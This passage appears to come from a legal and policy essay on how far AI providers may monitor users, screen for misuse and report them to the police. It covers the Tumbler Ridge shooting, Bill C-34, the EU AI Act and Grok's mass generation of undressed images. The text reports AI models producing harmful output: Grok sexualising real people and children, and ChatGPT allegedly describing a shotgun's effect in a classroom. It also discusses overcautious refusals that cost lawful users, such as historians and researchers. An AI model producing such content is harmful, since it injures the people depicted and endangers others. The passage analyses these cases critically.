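A provider can screen for misuse without letting its staff read so much, but each design in the table detects less misuse.

| Design | What staff can see | What the provider is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal without a record | Nothing | Repeated attempts, second accounts and plans spread over several chats |
| Summaries across many users | Groups of similar chats | One person with an unusual plan |
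| Deletion after a few days | Recent flagged chats | Plans that develop over months |
| Human review only after several flags | Chats from a few accounts | Someone who reveals a plan once |
| Sealed servers | Nothing | Anything the model itself fails to refuse |

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a tool of the second type in *Clio*. A model summarises each conversation without private details and groups similar summaries. Anthropic's analysts see only groups above a minimum size. The tool helped them find a network of accounts producing spam. It is useful against misuse that many accounts commit in the same way, but of little use against one person planning an attack.

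Waiting for a second flag before staff read a user's chats protects many lawful users. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful conversations and each lawful user has 100 conversations a year. If the errors are independent, staff would read the chats of about 0.5% of lawful users each year, instead of the 9.5% they would read if one flag were enough. The errors are not independent for a crime writer, whose conversations about the same book may be flagged repeatedly.

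Sealed servers are the closest AI equivalent of the locked archive on RapidShare. Apple introduced one such service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The server deletes the data after answering the request, and Apple designed it so that even its own engineers cannot see that data. The model can still refuse a dangerous request, but nobody can investigate the user, link two accounts or report the user to the police.

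A monitoring duty that involves human readers passes the necessity step of the proportionality test only if it achieves something that software alone can't. Human readers aren't needed to stop a model from reciting song lyrics, because software can withhold the text. They may be needed when a user is planning a shooting, because a refusal leaves the user free to carry out the plan, and software alone makes too many mistakes to justify sending the police to someone's home.

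### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school, and then herself (CP24, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). The company's software detected the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral.

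People inside OpenAI contested the decision. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees had considered alerting the authorities about posts describing gun violence. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, only after the shootings.

After OpenAI closed her account, she opened a second one, which the company's system for catching banned users missed. OpenAI found that account after the police had released her name.

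It is hard to say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Newsday reports that the police already knew the shooter from earlier contacts over her mental health. Learning of the chats might have prompted them to look again, or they might have filed the report without acting on it. A fair judgment of OpenAI's decision also depends on how many equally alarming accounts that summer belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

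OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

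Work on the criteria began "several months" before the letter, so it was probably under way before the attack. The letter does not mention reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review would be a comparatively mild duty, because it would affect only people whose chats staff have already read.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it should have warned the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI in September to hand over information about its policies and its exchanges with the shooter. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, The Canadian Press reported in October.

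The commissioner is also examining whether the chatbot's replies could have influenced behaviour. In September The Canadian Press covered an article alleging that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is accurate, the model failed to refuse, which it could have done without any human reading the conversation.

On 30 October OpenAI announced stricter limits of that sort. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will become more cautious when recent chats contain warning signs. A historian who asks about such attacks will get worse answers but won't be reported to the police.

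### Bills and laws on telling the police

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued after the shooting that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and that Canada needs a national minimum. The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. Clause 17 of the first-reading text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person.

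These would be guidelines, so the bill does not create a binding duty to report. It does put some pressure on chatbot operators, who would have to tell the Commission what criteria they use, how many reports they make, which police forces they report to and in what circumstances. The published version of this information would leave out the circumstances. A court hearing a negligence claim might also treat the guidelines as a measure of reasonable care.

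Under clause 12, nothing in the bill requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content, apart from possible rules on uploads of child abuse material. But clause 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The system has to recognise the intention first, so some automatic check of every conversation seems unavoidable, although no employee has to read the chat.

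The bill's duties for social media do not apply to private messages between users. The bill makes no such exception for chatbot conversations, even though people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. One reason for the difference is that a friend can alert others, while no other person may know what a user has told a chatbot.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). An Epoch Times article, which a Canadian civil liberties group republished, objects that the bill would make chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, and that unclear obligations backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would make them overcautious. The objection about fines is weaker for reporting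 than for the bill's binding duties, but a cautious company may not make that distinction.

Much depends on rules that have yet to be written. On 1 December, Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the parliamentary committee studying the bill that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later. In the government's legal assessment, *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada notes that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy "no more than reasonably necessary". This standard is close to the necessity step, and the Commission could apply it by advising companies to report a case only after a trained person has reviewed it.

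Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a host to inform the police promptly when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones. Whether it covers ChatGPT depends on whether OpenAI hosts its users' prompts, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue it does. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, takes the same view of prompts and wants chatbot companies to cooperate with the authorities. Kaun works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan a violent attack.

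Article 18 does not require a host to look for threats. It is unclear whether a company is "aware" of a conversation that software has flagged but nobody has read. If the company is not, it can avoid the duty to report by employing fewer reviewers.

### Where to set the threshold

The next table compares three thresholds using invented numbers. In this example, 100,000 users a year write something that gives some ground for suspicion, and 20 of them would go on to attack someone.

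| Threshold for a report | Reports | Attackers reported | Reports per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ground for suspicion | 100,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Credible risk, even without a stated plan | 2,000 | 12 | 167 |
| Specific and imminent plan | 200 | 4 | 50 |

In theory, the lowest threshold misses nobody. But if the police spent three hours on each report, they would need 300,000 hours, and the 20 attackers might get no more attention than the other 99,980 people. The strictest threshold spares nearly everyone a police report but misses 16 attackers, as OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The middle threshold depends most on the reviewers' skill, because they must recognise danger in someone who has not described a plan.

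Clause 17 sets a low standard. In Canadian criminal law, reasonable suspicion means a reasonable possibility rather than a probability, and the clause requires only suspicion of a "risk". The guidelines can and should narrow this standard. Article 18 has a similar weakness, although it at least requires the suspicion to concern a crime.

A strict threshold does catch some people. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean news article, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He named places she visited and claimed to have bought guns, which his lawyer later denied. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had supplied a target, a means and a date, so even the old criteria would probably have covered him.

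OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every billion messages at the mid-2025 rate of use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also gave no breakdown, so readers can't tell how many referrals concerned real danger. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The most useful figure it could include is the share of referrals in which the police found a genuine threat, but Bill C-34 does not require that figure.

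Anthropic has also reported users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two reports within six weeks, one about an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for making such reports. Without one, users can't know which conversations stay private.

### What reports of child abuse images show

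Police have much longer experience with reports of child abuse images. OpenAI explains that NCMEC reviews these reports before passing them on. US law punishes a provider that knowingly fails to report such material, but not one that reports too much.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and considered 99,375 of them, or 48%, not criminally relevant under German law. Irish police figures for 2020, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained, show that only 852 of 4,192 reports (20%) contained actual child abuse material. Another 471 (11%) were false positives, such as pictures of children playing on a beach.

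Even a careful report can turn out not to describe a crime. A picture may be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, or the report may contain too little information. These figures cover all kinds of online services, so they don't measure how accurate AI companies' reports are. They show that when the law penalises companies only for failing to report, police can expect a large share of the reports they receive not to describe a crime.

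Some of those reports are about innocent people. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not restore the account.

Reports of threats would probably be less accurate at the same threshold, because software can match a known abuse image by its fingerprint, but a sentence about killing someone may be a plan, a joke, a song lyric or a symptom of illness. Human review before the report helps, and OpenAI's small number of referrals suggests that its reviewers are selective. A law that fined companies for every missed threat would push them to be less selective.

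### General suspicion, blocking and reporting

The Düsseldorf court objected to the assumption that people used RapidShare mostly for piracy. A report about one person, made after an employee has read what that person wrote, rests on suspicion of that individual rather than on an assumption about users in general. A duty to pass on a serious threat that the company already knows about is fairly easy to defend.

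The objection is stronger against the initial search, especially when that search is meant to produce police reports rather than refusals. Software can refuse a request without anyone reading it, but someone has to read it before a sound report can be made. The user may learn of the report only when an officer arrives, and by then an appeal to the company can't undo it. The Federal Court of Justice tolerated the deletion of some lawful backups to stop piracy, but its reasoning does not extend to investigating the people who made them.

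The same court also accepted that a notice about one work could justify a search for more copies of it. Similarly, a threat that staff have confirmed can give the company a specific reason to look for that user's second account, but not to read anyone else's chats. OpenAI failed to search effectively for such an account before Tumbler Ridge.

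## The duties now placed on AI services, tested for proportionality

A duty to report a threat to the police begins when a particular person writes something. Lawmakers have given AI services other duties that begin earlier, some as soon as a company releases a model. RapidShare had to look for *The Reader* only after receiving the distributor's letter, so a duty that needs no such event requires a different justification.

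### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even without a complaint or suspicion, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

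A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

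Two of the code's requirements come close to monitoring. After release, a developer must keep gathering information about whether the model's risks are still acceptable. The code's examples include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, searches of public forums for signs of misuse, and log analysis that protects privacy. The developer must also take safety measures that suit the risk. The code lists filtering prompts or outputs as one option, alongside training the model to refuse and opening access to vetted users first. The code does not oblige anyone to read every conversation or report users to the police.

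The incident reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other serious harm. The reports describe what a model did or helped to cause, and they need not name a user. Australia waited about three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, so such deadlines would be an improvement there.

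The Düsseldorf court's objection to general suspicion applies only weakly to these duties, because they depend on what the model can do and would make sense even if every user were honest. The difficulty comes when a model is so capable that only checking every exchange reduces the risk enough, because the developer then has little real choice of measures. Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring untouched, but that ban may not cover a model's answers, so the developer would have to rely on proportionality. The code makes that easier because it lets a developer use a milder measure if the developer can show that it works as well.

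The code also has a gap for hosted services. Its duties fall on the model's developer, but the company running the model is the one that can see the prompts. A small firm that sells access to someone else's model usually has no duties under these rules. The developer does, but because it can't see the prompts, searching public forums is one of the few forms of monitoring left to it.

The Act has separate rules for monitoring "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, after release. These rules are not yet in force for most systems because the EU postponed them in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Under the amended rules, providers that only the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents directly to it, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

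The Act requires providers to mark all generated text, pictures, sound and video in a form that machines can detect, a duty that involves no search. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. A mark helps a social network recognise a generated picture without anyone reading the prompt behind it. It does little for the person shown, because a fake can be just as humiliating when it is labelled.

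### Scanning for child abuse material

The EU does not currently oblige messaging companies to scan for child abuse material. Its ePrivacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages, but a temporary exemption from 2021 let companies search for abuse images and grooming if they chose. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. In June, Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) reported on governments' efforts to bring it back.

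The European Parliament had rejected an extension without judicial review. By July it accepted that courts could not easily carry out this review (Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*). It asked instead to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026)). Member states adopted the new exemption on 23 July, and it does not cover encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). It is valid until 8 April 2028, while lawmakers negotiate a permanent law (Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*).

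The exemption concerns messages between people. A chatbot conversation involves only one person, so the ePrivacy rules on messages probably do not apply, and an AI provider can compare uploaded pictures with a list of known images under ordinary data protection law. The dispute still matters for AI because a permanent law could extend to other services, where the arguments would be much the same.

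Child-protection groups can point to the drop in reports after the legal basis for scanning first disappeared in December 2020. Facebook stopped scanning in Europe, and NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports from the EU over the following 18 weeks. This is strong evidence that voluntary scanning produces most of the reports, but weaker evidence that it protects children, since German police later found nearly half of NCMEC's reports irrelevant under German law. Civil-liberties groups such as EDRi object that scanning treats everyone's private messages as suspect and that making it compulsory would put encryption at risk.

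Whether a duty to scan is proportionate depends largely on what the software looks for. Suppose people send 100 million pictures a day through a service. Matching hashes against a list of known abuse images will produce almost no false matches if the list is sound. A classifier that searches for new abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful pictures would produce about 100,000 false flags a day. Detecting grooming is harder still because the software has to interpret conversations. On these assumptions, only the search for known images is easy to defend as proportionate.

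Child-protection groups rightly reply that a hash list contains only images somebody has already found. A new image may show a child whose abuse is continuing, which makes each correct flag much more valuable. This could justify using a classifier where hash matching alone would miss those children, but not sending its raw results to the police. Parliament's abandoned demand for judicial review would have come closest to the RapidShare rulings, because a court would have had to find a reason for a search before it took place.

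### Companion chatbots and self-harm

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. These chatbots keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. California also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. From July 2027, the state will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without information that identifies users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

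An operator can't recognise a suicidal message without checking messages, so these laws in effect require a search of every companion conversation. The referral affects only people whose words trigger it. As under Canada's Bill C-34, software can carry out both the search and the referral without showing the conversation to an employee.

Most referrals could still be mistaken. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have suicidal plans or intent. If software recognised 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about one referral in eight would go to someone in that group. This precision is acceptable because a person flagged by mistake, such as a novelist, can ignore a helpline number. It clearly would not be acceptable if each flag led to a police visit, so the laws are proportionate largely because the response is so mild.

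The case for protecting children is stronger still. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children are more likely to use chatbots than adults, two thirds of whom do, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. But a law that gives minors extra protection creates pressure to find out which users are minors. California limits that pressure by applying the duty only to users the operator knows are minors, so a child who lies about their age gets less protection.

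### The UK's power over chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services in the UK to reduce the risk of illegal content and remove any they find. These duties date from March 2025 and cover search services and services on which users share content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. Two equally risky chatbots can therefore have different duties because only one of them searches the web.

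In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred regulation (RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) follows that approach. It lets a minister extend the Online Safety Act to illegal material made with AI, and to AI services that help people commit "priority offences", the serious crimes listed in the older Act. The power is in force, but the duties are not yet. The government must report on its progress by 31 December. On 8 December it opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027 and covers image generators and agents as well as chatbots. Regulations are to follow next year (DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)).

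The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) argues that a flexible power will keep the rules "targeted and proportionate", because the minister can exempt some kinds of service and set thresholds for others. It also concedes that there was not yet evidence available about which measures work. This lack of evidence is a sensible reason to consult before writing the rules, but it means Parliament approved the power without being able to judge how much the duties would burden lawful users. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expected that chatbots would need tailored rules and that these would complicate a law that is already too prescriptive.

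The power is broad, most clearly in three respects. The minister can apply duties to every kind of illegal AI-generated content, even where the corresponding duty on social media covers only the most serious kinds. Ofcom can already make platforms use approved software against child abuse material, including in private communications, and it could receive similar powers for AI services. A duty to prevent people from "facilitating" offences could also make a provider judge why somebody is asking a question.

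Immigration offences show why that last duty is risky. They are on the list of priority offences, so a provider might have to decide whether a question about crossing the Channel comes from a smuggler, a journalist or a frightened relative. All three may use the same words, in which case a classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone. A duty to refuse specific help, such as producing a forged passport, would be far easier to apply than a duty to detect everyone who might be facilitating an offence.

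The existing Act provides some protection by requiring "proportionate" measures and taking account of the provider's size and the risks on its service. Separate sections require services to handle complaints and to consider users' freedom of expression and privacy. But the 2026 Act lets the minister apply "any or all" of these duties to AI services. Regulations could therefore impose the search without the complaint procedure, which would make them much harder to defend.

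### Verifying who the customer is

Some proposals would have cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested such checks for customers who buy enough computing to train the most advanced models. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

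An identity check is less intrusive than reading someone's prompts, but it ends anonymous use. The Federal Court of Justice treated the anonymity RapidShare offered as one reason for its heavier duty, but never ordered it to identify its users. Losing anonymity would matter more for a chatbot than for a file host, because someone who wants to ask about an abortion or a violent husband may stay silent if the question is linked to their identity.

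The burden of a duty to verify identity depends on how many customers it covers. If each check costs $1, verifying 1,000 large buyers of computing costs $1,000, while verifying a billion chatbot users costs $1 billion, nearly all of it spent on people who would never misuse the service. The large buyers are also mostly companies that already sign contracts in their own names. The duty is therefore easy to justify for very large purchases of computing, but not for everyone who uses a chatbot.

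Between those extremes, a provider can verify only the people who want to use a risky function, as OpenAI does for security testers. Verification then gives lawful users access they would otherwise lack. A reliable nationality check might also have let American users keep Fable 5 when it was withdrawn in June 2026. A law that requires verification should require a way for individuals to apply, which OpenAI's biology programme lacks.

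### Grok and the provider's own conduct

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a few words under someone's photograph and have Grok publicly post an edited version showing that person undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes edited pictures of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm, and reports at least 23,000 child abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that number from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in eleven days. The Center counted sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children, and a criminal court might not class all of them as abuse material. Even if only a tenth qualified, Grok would still have made more than 200 a day.

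The Center also estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images of people of any age in those eleven days, roughly 65% of the total. Fontana and colleagues confirmed a far lower share, 3%, in February and March. The difference doesn't measure the effect of X's later restrictions, because the Center did not limit its count to real people whose photographs users had asked Grok to alter.

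On 9 January, X limited image editing through Grok on its network to paying subscribers. Days later it announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user. Fontana and colleagues found their 1,526 cases after that announcement. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit generated content still on Grok's platform.

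X blamed the users. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). File hosts have traditionally made the same argument, and the users did choose the victims. But RapidShare did not make the films on its servers, whereas Grok generated the bodies in these images and xAI decided what Grok could generate.

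Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January, the UK's data protection regulator announced its own, and the EU announced one at the end of that month (PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'*). JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* notes that Ofcom could not investigate xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, writing for Verfassungsblog, identify the same gap in EU law, where the Commission can act against X for including Grok but not necessarily against Grok itself. The harm takes seconds, but the main legal question was still open after eleven months. Ofcom was still publishing updates in October (Ofcom (2026)), and Vergnolle describes the Commission's investigation as undecided in December.

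Vergnolle's strongest evidence comes from X's reports to regulators. Very large platforms must assess their own risks every year, and none of the three assessments X has published mentions Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The Federal Court of Justice found RapidShare's efforts insufficient even though it had seventeen people working on misuse.

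Neither Vergnolle's article nor Bassini and Palumbo's mentions RapidShare, although both discuss how rules for intermediaries should apply to AI. The comparison is still useful. The Federal Court of Justice widened RapidShare's duties because the company had increased the danger by choosing a business model in which income grew with downloads and by allowing anonymous use.

Grok closely parallels RapidShare on income. xAI advertised a "spicy" mode for generating video, and from 9 January people had to pay to edit images through Grok's account on X. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The German judges had to infer from download numbers that piracy was good for RapidShare's business. A regulator could examine Grok's advertising and product settings directly, which is better evidence than a general belief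 about which files are popular.

Anonymity is a weaker reason for a wider duty here than it was in the RapidShare rulings. RapidShare's uploaders were hard to trace, whereas requests to Grok on X were public and came from accounts that X could suspend. Repeat requesters accounted for more than half of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, and X could have done a great deal against them without reading anyone's private messages.

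xAI also has a much weaker case than RapidShare for waiting for a notice before acting, because it could have discovered that Grok would undress people by trying such requests. RapidShare could not know which of its files were illegal until somebody told it.

### The new ban on sexual fakes

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, as Jarovsky explains, systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small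 companies.

The second part of the ban resembles the German doctrine of increased danger, but it applies before any notice. Under the RapidShare rulings, a risky business model affected how thoroughly the company had to search after receiving a notice, whereas under the AI Act a risky design without safeguards is itself a violation.

The ban does not necessarily require anyone to monitor users. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, and a provider could also train its model to refuse prohibited requests. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). The guidelines ought to say that a provider whose model reliably refuses such requests need not also record who made them.

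A provider can't tell whether the woman in a photograph consented, which would be a serious problem if it had to decide each case. It can instead refuse all such edits of real people. Judging by the Grok data, this would probably block few edits that the person shown had agreed to. Users claimed to be that person in 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases. Even if all 57 told the truth, a general refusal would have denied them a picture and prevented 1,469 others. If the refusal relied on the researchers' AI model, it would also have blocked 1,117 images that the human reviewer did not confirm, about 2% of all the images. Those users could try another edit, so their loss is much smaller than that of a deleted backup, and the harm prevented is much greater than that of film piracy.

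Britain has chosen a narrower offence. The Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to make or supply a tool made or adapted for creating fake intimate images. This covers an app sold for digitally undressing people, but less clearly covers a general chatbot with poor safeguards. The Act also requires platforms and search services to act within 48 hours when someone reports an intimate image shared without consent. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) notes that the removal duty extends to identical copies. People can evade exact matching by altering the image slightly, as pirates could with RapidShare's filter.

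Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that notices come too late in any case, since the harm has already happened and victims have to find the pictures themselves. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and report that deepfake pornography depicts or is associated with one in six of the women. That figure includes more than the women depicted. They found manipulated images online for eight members, all women, while 22 members had their names on pages that linked to undressing apps. Eight is still too many, and the links show how easily anyone could add to that number.

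Shultz and colleagues find that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. This is a problem for the AI Act's ban as well, because anonymous sites abroad may not comply, even though large providers will. They therefore want duties for app stores, payment companies and search engines. A duty on a payment company to stop serving a named undressing site is specific and involves no search of anyone's conversations, so it may achieve more than stricter screening at services that already refuse undressing requests.

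### The duties compared

| Question | AI Act and code of practice | EU message scanning | Companion laws | UK chatbot rules | Customer verification | EU ban on sexual fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force for the most powerful models | Voluntary, until April 2028 | In effect in New York and California | Power in force, duties expected from 2027 | US proposal from 2024 | In force since 2 December |
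| What does the company examine? | The model, and use of it where necessary | Pictures and messages | Conversations | Outputs, possibly users' aims | Identity, sometimes purchases | Image requests or outputs |
| Whose use? | Possibly everyone's | Everyone's, except on encrypted apps | Every companion user's | Probably everyone's | Foreign or very large customers' | Anyone's who edits pictures of people |
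| What triggers it? | Release of a powerful model | The company's own choice | Offering a companion chatbot | Not yet decided | Opening an account or buying computing | A foreseeable risk without safeguards |
| What is the likely error? | Refusals of lawful research | Few for known images, many for new ones | Unneeded referrals | High if intent matters | Excluding people without documents | Refusals of edits made with consent |
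| Who pays? | The developer | The messaging company | The operator | The provider | The cloud company | The provider |
| Can a user appeal? | The code gives no such right | Yes, by complaining to the company | Little need | Only if the regulations provide for it | Not settled | The ban gives no such right |
| Would a narrower measure do? | Often, and the code allows it | Yes, for known images | Probably not | Yes, a list of prohibited help | Yes, checks for risky functions only | A reliable refusal, without records |

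Companies bear the cost of every duty, but they can't all pass it on in the same way. A developer with a billion users can easily afford a classifier. The AI Act allows for this by reserving its strictest duties for the most powerful models and limiting small companies' fines. The UK could do the same with its thresholds, but it should base them on what a service can do as well as on its size, because a small image site can make fake nude images of as many people as its servers can handle.

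Appeals are the weakest row in the table. EU law requires platforms such as X to handle complaints about moderation, but that duty does not apply to search engines, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not give its users this right. If a provider wrongly refuses a biologist's request under the AI Act, the biologist has to rely on the company's goodwill. An appeal may be unnecessary when a service only shows a helpline number or refuses to make a picture, but it is essential when a provider closes an account or reports somebody. None of the new AI duties in the table clearly guarantees one. The EU Court of Justice accepted upload filters in *Poland* partly because users could complain and have a person review the decision. On that reasoning, a law that leads AI providers to ban users should not leave appeals to the providers' terms of service.

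Regulators and child-protection groups can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that X could have made every argument for waiting, narrowing or testing in 2025, and that the delay harmed children. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) tightened the British rules for sites and apps on 16 November for similar reasons. But Grok's failure was a failure to restrain a product, and better refusals would have prevented most of the harm without anyone monitoring its lawful users. The case supports strict duties on design much more than wider surveillance of conversations.
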